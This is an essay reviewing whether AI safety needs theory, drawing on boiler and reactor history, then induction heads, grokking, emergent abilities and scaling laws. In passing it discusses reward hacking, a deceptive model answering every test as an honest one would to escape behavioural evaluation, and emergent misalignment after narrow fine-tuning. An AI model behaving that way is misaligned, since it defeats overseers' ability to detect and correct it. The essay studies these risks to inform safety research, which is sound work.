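Defenders use the history of steam to argue that dangerous technologies eventually need theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, citing the historian Donald Cardwell, say that accidents multiplied as engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, and that thermodynamics became necessary for safety. Hoogland's talk describes the explosion of a steamboat's boiler at Norwich in 1817, which killed ten people by his account. The House of Commons set up a select committee, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron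 instead of cast iron. Hoogland says that the committee also wanted long-term research, and that thermodynamics arrived some decades later.

The dates are awkward for this argument. The committee made its practical recommendations seven years before thermodynamics began, and more than thirty years before physicists settled its two main laws. None of the three measures requires it. What a boilermaker needs to know is how much pressure the metal can take, which is a question about the strength of materials. For a thin cylindrical boiler, the main stress in the wall is

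stress = pressure × radius / thickness

In a boiler with a radius of 24 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick, a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch puts the plates under a stress of 6,400 pounds per square inch. If corrosion removes half the thickness, the stress doubles, and inspectors can find the thin plate without understanding entropy.

Thermodynamics instead explains how much work an engine can get out of heat. It shows that hotter steam allows greater efficiency. In an ordinary boiler, hotter steam also means higher pressure, so the theory gave engineers another reason to build more dangerous engines.

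Many explosions also had human causes. Yodaiken (2005), in *Why programs fail and get hacked*, quotes the historian Richard Hills on an explosion at Greenwich in 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Yodaiken compares software to boilers before they had safety equipment, and so draws a different lesson than Hoogland does. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson had already compared software to steam engines in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), an article about computers that control dangerous systems.

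The later history mostly concerns inspection and experiment. The US Congress passed Steamboat Acts in 1838 and 1852, the second of which required boiler tests and licensed engineers. Investigators at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments that included a study of the gauge cocks engineers used to judge the water level, according to an account quoted in a sailors' forum discussion of Leveson's article. In Britain, Edward Bindon Marten, chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, published the company's accounts of explosions in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) because he thought they would be useful to anyone responsible for working boilers safely.

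By then the laws of thermodynamics were about twenty years old, but engineers were still learning mainly from failures. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a history of pressure vessels, describes progress from the second half of the nineteenth century as largely empirical for many decades. Catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare. The remedies overlapped, so it is hard to divide the credit, but their timing and nature suggest that inspection, better materials and better fittings contributed much more than thermodynamics. However, the same history attributes the much higher early rate of explosions to people building high-pressure boilers before they understood them well. Understanding therefore mattered, but much of it came from examining failed boilers.

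Hoogland's own analogy leads to a similar conclusion. He compares wrought iron to AI systems that are easier to interpret, safety valves to guardrails, and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. On that reading, the measures that made boilers safer correspond to the empirical safety work that developers already do.

Nuclear power, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention, is a better example for their argument. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation were 0.1% larger than the last and took a ten-thousandth of a second, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, much too fast for an operator to respond. In a uranium reactor, however, about 0.65% of the neutrons appear only after a delay, usually of seconds. With the same 0.1% excess, these delayed neutrons hold growth to between 1% and 2% per second. If the excess is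 larger than the delayed share, they no longer keep growth slow. Designers have to know this before they switch a reactor on, because learning it from accidents would be disastrous.

Whether safety needs theory therefore depends on what AI failures will be like. Boilers exploded one at a time and left wreckage for engineers to examine. If AI failures are similarly local and visible, developers may learn from them as boilermakers did. If a model's faults can stay hidden until it can do irreversible harm, developers will need reliable knowledge beforehand, as reactor designers did. Physicists discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, three years before the first reactor ran. AI developers are already releasing powerful models, but Simon estimates that a comprehensive theory is about a decade away.

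## Induction heads and the sudden onset of in-context learning

If dangerous abilities can appear abruptly during training, developers need some warning of them. The best-studied abrupt change in language models comes early in training, when they become much better at using the text in their prompts. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic traced this change to components they had named induction heads the year before, and argued that the finding mattered for safety. Many others have built on the work, which has changed beliefs and research agendas but no procedure that developers use on deployed models. It is therefore a good test case for whether a result with only that kind of influence has transferred to safety.

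### How an induction head works

A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token a head computes a key, which encodes what the token's position contains, and a query, which determines which keys count as a match. The head compares the current query with the keys of all the positions so far and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

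weight on position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

It then copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A head "attends to" the positions that get most of the weight.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter is a token, and the model has to predict the next token.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of B now carries the information "preceded by A", and the position of C carries "preceded by B".
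2. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches any position that carries "preceded by A". Only the position of B does, so it gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies B from there and raises the model's probability that the next token is B.

If the matching position scores 6 and the other three score 0, the match gets 403/406 of the weight, or about 99%, since e⁶ is about 403. In a text of 500 tokens, the same scores would give it only about 45%. A head that works over long texts therefore needs to score the match much higher than the other positions, and a score of 10 would raise the weight to 98%.

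The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no induction heads because the matching step uses information that an earlier layer must already have moved. Theorists later found that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially wider.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, using copies saved at intervals during training. Most of the models were too complicated to analyse weight by weight, so the researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and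 raised that token's probability.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Early in training, the gap was less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it grew to about 0.4, so p was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in both small and large models.

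Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models had no induction heads and very little in-context learning. The models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book also changed. They became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

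Timing alone could not show that induction heads caused the improvement. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine layers in general, which would have made induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

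A smeared key mixes a token's own key with the previous token's, in a proportion learned during training. Smeared keys replace the previous-token head, so a model needs only one layer to form an induction head. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and in two-layer models the improvement came earlier than usual.

The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed an attention head from a trained model and measured the effect. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

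The evidence for large models was much weaker. Practical transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately, and in-context learning could arise from these layers interacting with attention. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and only 14 or 15 copies of each saved during training, too few to date the changes precisely. It found suggestive examples in the 13-billion-weight model. One head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples in an invented sorting task. These heads could do more than literal copying, but the team could not tell from a few examples how much of the model's in-context learning depended on them.

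Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning by type of model. They rated it strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models.

### The safety argument

The main safety argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that if a network's behaviour can change abruptly, a harmful tendency might appear before anyone has prepared for it. The paper gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Studying one phase change closely might teach researchers something about others.

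In-context learning is itself a safety concern, because it lets a model's behaviour change over a long prompt while its weights stay fixed, so tests on short prompts may not predict behaviour on long ones. Some safety researchers had also suggested that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimization, in which a trained network searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the intended one. Olsson and colleagues saw no sign of this, and in small models the much simpler copying rule seemed to be the main mechanism. This was mildly reassuring about small models but gave little evidence about large ones.

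The argument about surprise depends on whether lessons from this phase change apply to dangerous ones. This change is harmless and occurs in every model with enough layers, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. Researchers can reproduce and study it as often as they like, whereas a dangerous ability might first appear in a model unlike any trained before.

### Studies of how the heads form

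Later studies found more gradual changes inside the network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined how the circuits form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, reports that many heads in that study learned to copy gradually, and that their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a two-layer transformer. The link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, but most of the improvement in copying and in-context learning came after about step 8,500.

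An internal measure changed thousands of steps before the behaviour did, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a warning system. But the researchers knew which heads to measure only because they had already studied the finished circuit.

Mathematical accounts came about two years after the experiments. In 2024, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They changed the probabilities between sequences, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence in front of it instead of memorising them. In the sequence X Y X X Y X, for example, X is more common, so a model that only counts symbols predicts X next. But the earlier Xs were followed by Y, X and Y, so a model that counts pairs predicts Y. During training, the models first guessed uniformly, then counted symbols, then counted pairs. An induction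 head can count pairs by spreading its attention over every token that followed an earlier X, and Edelman and colleagues showed mathematically that this gives the best possible prediction for such data.

The derivation explains why training should favour induction heads when the data have this structure. It is a retrodiction, though, and natural text isn't a Markov chain with a handful of symbols. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turned to ordinary text and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens a model sees before induction heads start to form:

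tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text passages in each training batch, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 410 million for batches of 512 passages of the same length. The fit was very close (correlation 0.986) for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

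A developer can evaluate this formula before training begins and use it to forecast this one event, but the forecast can be inaccurate. Olsson and colleagues' small models saw about a million tokens per step in passages of 8,192 tokens. The formula puts their phase change at roughly 360 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues placed it between 1 and 3 billion. The two teams used different data and dated the change differently. Olsson's team also raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the gap. The formula omits such settings, and without a derivation it is hard to know which of them matter.

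Induction heads also became a standard test case for developmental interpretability, which looks for phase changes during training, partly with tools from singular learning theory. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence from these tools as largely retrospective, because researchers detect a transition and match it to a known event after training has finished.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

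The claim about large models remained unresolved until other groups ran ablations on them. Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new four-letter string followed a repeating pattern such as X H X H. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

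The intact model's accuracy was 91.3%. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut it to 59.7%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. Crosbie and Shutova then kept the induction heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier matches. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the drop from removing the heads came from losing the matching step.

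*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identified a confound in this apparently strong support for Olsson's hypothesis. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Suppose a prompt lists Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and then gives Egypt. Copying cannot produce "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt. Function-vector heads supply something like the instruction "give the capital". If researchers add these heads' outputs to a model reading scrambled examples, the model can often still do the task.

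In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, Yin and Steinhardt found little or no overlap between the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads in bulk therefore also removed heads that contributed somewhat to function vectors.

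Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights, while keeping the top function-vector heads, reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. But on Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

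Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" for both learning a task from examples and predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished these two abilities but expected them to go together on average. Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns fall in between, since a model can do well on them by matching the new string to similar earlier ones.

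Models might still need induction heads to develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

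Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training two models with a billion weights each. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair, which was 31.7% of the total. This made the training signal for copying much weaker.

| Test | Ordinary training | Copying left out of the loss |
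|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks that require new answers, at the end | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, which stayed at 93.5%. The altered model never went through the usual phase change, yet it learned tasks from examples at about the same time as the ordinary one. In the standard version of the tasks, the correct answer sometimes appears among the examples, so the ordinary model could benefit from copying it. When the answer was kept out of the examples, the altered model did better than the ordinary one.

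This evidence is limited because accuracy was low throughout and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. The altered model also still developed some weak induction heads, so the experiment shows that this kind of learning does not require the abrupt phase change, but not that a model can learn this way without any induction heads.

By Olsson's measure, the altered model's in-context learning seemed to get worse during training, even as the model learned to do new tasks from examples. A developer who monitored only that measure for warning signs would have missed the more important ability.

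Other recent work supports a narrower role for induction heads, in which they remain crucial for spotting literal patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences when researchers removed all their induction heads, and that a 3-billion-weight model did only somewhat better than chance. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction heads stopped a model from detecting the target patterns.

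*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms Yin and Steinhardt's division of labour and finds that removing induction heads does more harm later in a text. But even copying depends on more than attention heads. In the smallest of the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

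### From research to safety practice

There appears to be no published evaluation, monitor or training decision for a deployed model that relied on the discovery of induction heads. Developers keep some of their methods private, so an unpublished use is possible. Barez and colleagues looked broadly at how knowledge of training could help safety. They found no published system that, at scale, tracks a quantity during training, intervenes if it leaves an acceptable range set in advance, and then tests the model again. They describe only separate pieces of such a system.

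The nearest candidate for a safety application is gradient routing, a 2024 method that controls which weights can learn from examples of a chosen concept. A developer could confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to one region of the network and then disable that region. Barez and colleagues call the smeared-key experiment an antecedent because it showed that a change in architecture can control when and whether a mechanism forms. The two are similar, but that doesn't show that the inventors of gradient routing needed the earlier result. The method also doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on the region it creates.

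The case that induction heads influenced research agendas is much stronger. Their formation is a sudden change that researchers can reproduce with little compute, measure inside the network and shift by altering the architecture, and a line of work on training now uses it as a reference point. The discovery also gave researchers a test on repeated random tokens, which later teams built into standard software. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses this test to date a turning point in training.

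Work on induction heads gave researchers good reason to think that a sudden change in behaviour can have an identifiable mechanism. Many also came to believe that large models learn from examples mainly through induction heads. That belief went beyond what Olsson and colleagues had claimed to show, and it now looks wrong.

This counts as transfer because safety researchers changed what they believed and what they worked on. Most of the credit belongs to interpretability and experiment, with mathematical theory coming later. The work could make deployed models safer, but it has not yet done so. To monitor a model for a dangerous ability, researchers would need to specify an internal sign of the ability before they had seen it, and they could design the test for induction heads only after finding some.

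## Grokking and the hope of forecasting sudden changes

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns to answer new ones. Induction heads are one mechanism among many in a language model, but grokking occurs in networks so small that researchers have almost completely explained one of them. If understanding the inside of a network makes it possible to forecast sudden changes in its behaviour, forecasting should be easiest in these networks.

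### Learning long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network was trained on half of the division table's 9,312 entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the symbols were related from those entries alone.

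Accuracy on the training entries was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. An engineer who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

The delay depends heavily on the set-up. Networks trained on a larger share of a table improved on the training entries and the unseen ones at about the same time. On a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, greatly reduced the amount of data a network needed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and also eliminated it from arithmetic tasks, so the delay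 is a real effect but not an inevitable part of learning.

### How a network adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 and found that it had learned to convert addition into rotation around a circle. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it grokked after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

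A smaller modulus, such as 7, makes the method easier to follow. The numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so each step is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Adding 5 and 4 means turning by 257.1° and then by 205.7°. The total is about 462.9°, a full circle plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 is 2 modulo 7.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. If w is the angle of one step, then

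cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only for the right answer. The network does this with several step sizes, called frequencies, and adds up the scores. At frequency 2 each step is twice as large. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

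| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answers. This is especially important with 113 numbers, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five frequencies.

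Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. About 15% of the units in the MLP layer did not fit the account neatly, but researchers have explained few other trained networks as fully.

### Progress measures

Once they knew the algorithm, the team could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They built two progress measures, which are quantities that change fairly smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only the five frequencies in the output, and it falls as the network develops the rotation method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they delete those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead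 of memory.

These measures divided training into three stages:

1. Memorization (up to epoch 1,400). The network learned its training examples without using the five frequencies.
2. Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
3. Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped.

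The network had therefore largely learned the rotation method before any behavioural test revealed it. An evaluator who tested only the network's behaviour at epoch 9,000 would have missed an ability already detectable in its internals.

As with induction heads, however, the team knew what to measure only because it had analysed the finished network, and networks from other training runs use different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come. They hoped that someone would find measures that work for any task, perhaps by testing them on many small networks.

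### Circuit efficiency

Why would a network abandon a memorised solution that already works? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training with weight decay minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit (an internal mechanism) efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. If a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and then shift towards the general circuit, because doing so lowers the total loss.

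The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its weights must grow with the training set, while a general circuit already handles new examples without larger weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that for a given level of confidence memorising adds 1 to the sum of squared weights for every 100 examples, while the general circuit's sum is 20 however many examples there are. Memorising is then more efficient below 2,000 examples and less efficient above. Changing α multiplies both circuits' weight penalties by the same factor, so the crossover stays at 2,000 examples.

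This reasoning led the team to predict behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset smaller than the crossing point, it should go back to memorising and lose its ability on new examples. The team called this ungrokking. They predicted that a sharp boundary would separate dataset sizes that preserve the ability from sizes that destroy it, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy. Experiments on modular addition clearly confirmed both predictions, and further tasks gave similar results.

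The team also looked for semi-grokking, in which a network near the crossing point ends up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for semi-grokking but didn't strictly imply it. The team also guessed that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

Chan's complaint that theorists mostly explain what experimenters already know does not apply to ungrokking. But most of the argument is informal, and the mathematics covers a simulation with two fixed circuits. The theory relies on weight decay, although Power and colleagues had seen grokking without it. It also predicts how much data a network needs in order to grok, but not when it will do so. That would require knowing why the general circuit develops slowly, which Varma and colleagues leave open. (One proposal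 is that feature learning starts late.)

The theory predicts a sharp jump only if a model has two distinct families of circuits with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many families that differ widely in speed and efficiency, so a large model could pass through them gradually. In ungrokking, a network can lose an ability while its accuracy on the current training data stays perfect. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset might erode its good behaviour in the same unnoticed way, but these experiments did not test that.

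### Whether the jumps are real

Safety researchers hope to predict dangerous abilities before they appear. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests identifying the pretraining loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to emerge, so that developers can prepare their evaluations in time. Early warning is more important for deception, because a model waiting for a chance to deceive may answer every test question as an honest model would. Measuring the model's internals might then be the only way to detect the danger.

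This hope matters most if dangerous abilities do arrive suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. These jumps occur between models of different sizes, whereas grokking occurs within one training run.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

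chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| p | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

With each 0.2 increase in p, answers have one fewer wrong token on average. But the first increase raises the share of fully correct answers by 14 percentage points, and the second raises it by 42.

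When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens, the apparent jumps became smooth curves. A larger test set showed that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

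Later experiments support that caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured by the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds on a toy recall task, at about the same loss for every model size tested. Knowing a threshold could help a developer prepare for the next model, but someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it.

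Random variation between training runs also makes forecasting harder. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance depending on their random seed, and the clusters remained when performance was measured with a continuous score. A smooth average over many runs may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who can afford to train only one frontier model.

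The objection about metrics does not apply to grokking, because test loss is continuous and still dropped suddenly in the modular-addition network. A network's behaviour can therefore change abruptly even when the mechanism behind it developed gradually.

For some safety questions, an all-or-nothing score is still the right one. For example, a cyberattack with twenty steps might fail if any step fails. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 67%, so a smooth improvement in skill produces an abrupt rise in danger. Evaluators can make such jumps less surprising by measuring success on each step, which is a practical use of the argument about metrics.

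### Forecasts in language models

A language model sees most of its pretraining text only about once, so it cannot memorise by repetition as the arithmetic networks did. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, still looked for grokking in ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low, then paired groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions. Performance on the questions improved well after the loss on the matching passages had settled. The timing differed between groups, so the model as a whole did not improve in a single jump.

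Some of the suddenness follows from their method. They grouped the questions by when in training the model began to get them consistently right, so accuracy on each group had to rise at about that time. The delay after memorising is better evidence of something like grokking.

Li and colleagues also propose two progress measures based on routing in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss had settled, the routes for different passages became more alike, and each route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both changes correlated strongly with benchmark scores. The measures take little compute and don't require knowing the algorithm the model eventually learns. However, the benchmarks covered mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, and a measure of general progress might not distinguish a dangerous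 ability from a useful one.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets a stricter test than correlation. A forecaster must predict when an ability will appear, give a margin of error, and count false alarms on networks that cannot acquire it. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, Howe used the formation of previous-token heads as a warning that induction would follow. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning typically came 975 steps earlier, compared with 50 steps for a rule based on training loss. Without changing the forecasting rule, Howe then applied it to 20 new networks with two different set-ups, and induction appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

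Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token is useful in itself, all ten networks that could not learn induction set off false alarms. Howe eliminated the false alarms by also requiring an early sign in the network's behaviour. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between warning and event, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one. In the grokking experiments, a forecast based on the overall size of the weights worked on ordinary runs but gave no advance notice when Howe altered training to control that size.

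These results come from one researcher's preprint on very small models, and Howe says it does not establish that they hold for frontier models. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows which internal change precedes them. A developer also cannot train thirty copies of a frontier model to calibrate the forecast, or count false alarms by training others that lack the ability.

It is hard to find a published case in which a progress measure gave warning of a dangerous capability or deceptive behaviour in a frontier model before ordinary tests did. The nearest example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of bad conduct makes it misbehave much more widely. Certain internal features predict this in fine-tuned models. This is relevant to safety, but researchers had already seen the behaviour, and the original hope was to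 foresee new ones.

Research on grokking has most clearly influenced what safety researchers believe. It gave them a well-understood case of a network developing an ability before its behaviour showed it, and so a reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone. It also shaped research agendas, since the searches for progress measures in language models build on it. Modular addition lets researchers test ideas about training against a known algorithm, and Varma and colleagues used the earlier analysis of it to measure the strength of each circuit. There is no sign yet that grokking research has changed the procedures developers use on deployed models.

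## Scaling laws and safety plans built on prediction

Research on grokking has not produced a reliable way to forecast when a large model will gain a new ability, but researchers can forecast a model's loss much more reliably. Since 2020, they have used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, to predict loss from a model's size, its training data and the amount of computation (compute) used in training. Companies and legislators have since written safety rules that treat compute as a sign of possible danger. These rules work only if lower loss predictably makes models more capable, and greater capability predictably makes them more dangerous.

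### The formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

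The team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later estimated, the formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. Its size penalty is smaller (0.0503) but its data penalty is larger (0.1321), so its predicted loss is 2.000, which is 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's. At these losses, Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.9%, compared with 13.5% for Gopher. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and nobody could have predicted that gain from the formula.

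### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the 2024 re-fit

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first influential scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found smooth trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, with each doubling of a model's size cutting its loss by about 5%. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers roughly followed this advice and trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each.

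Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports further explanations from other groups, including differences in which weights were counted and how the optimizer was tuned. These ordinary experimental choices changed how the industry allocated its compute.

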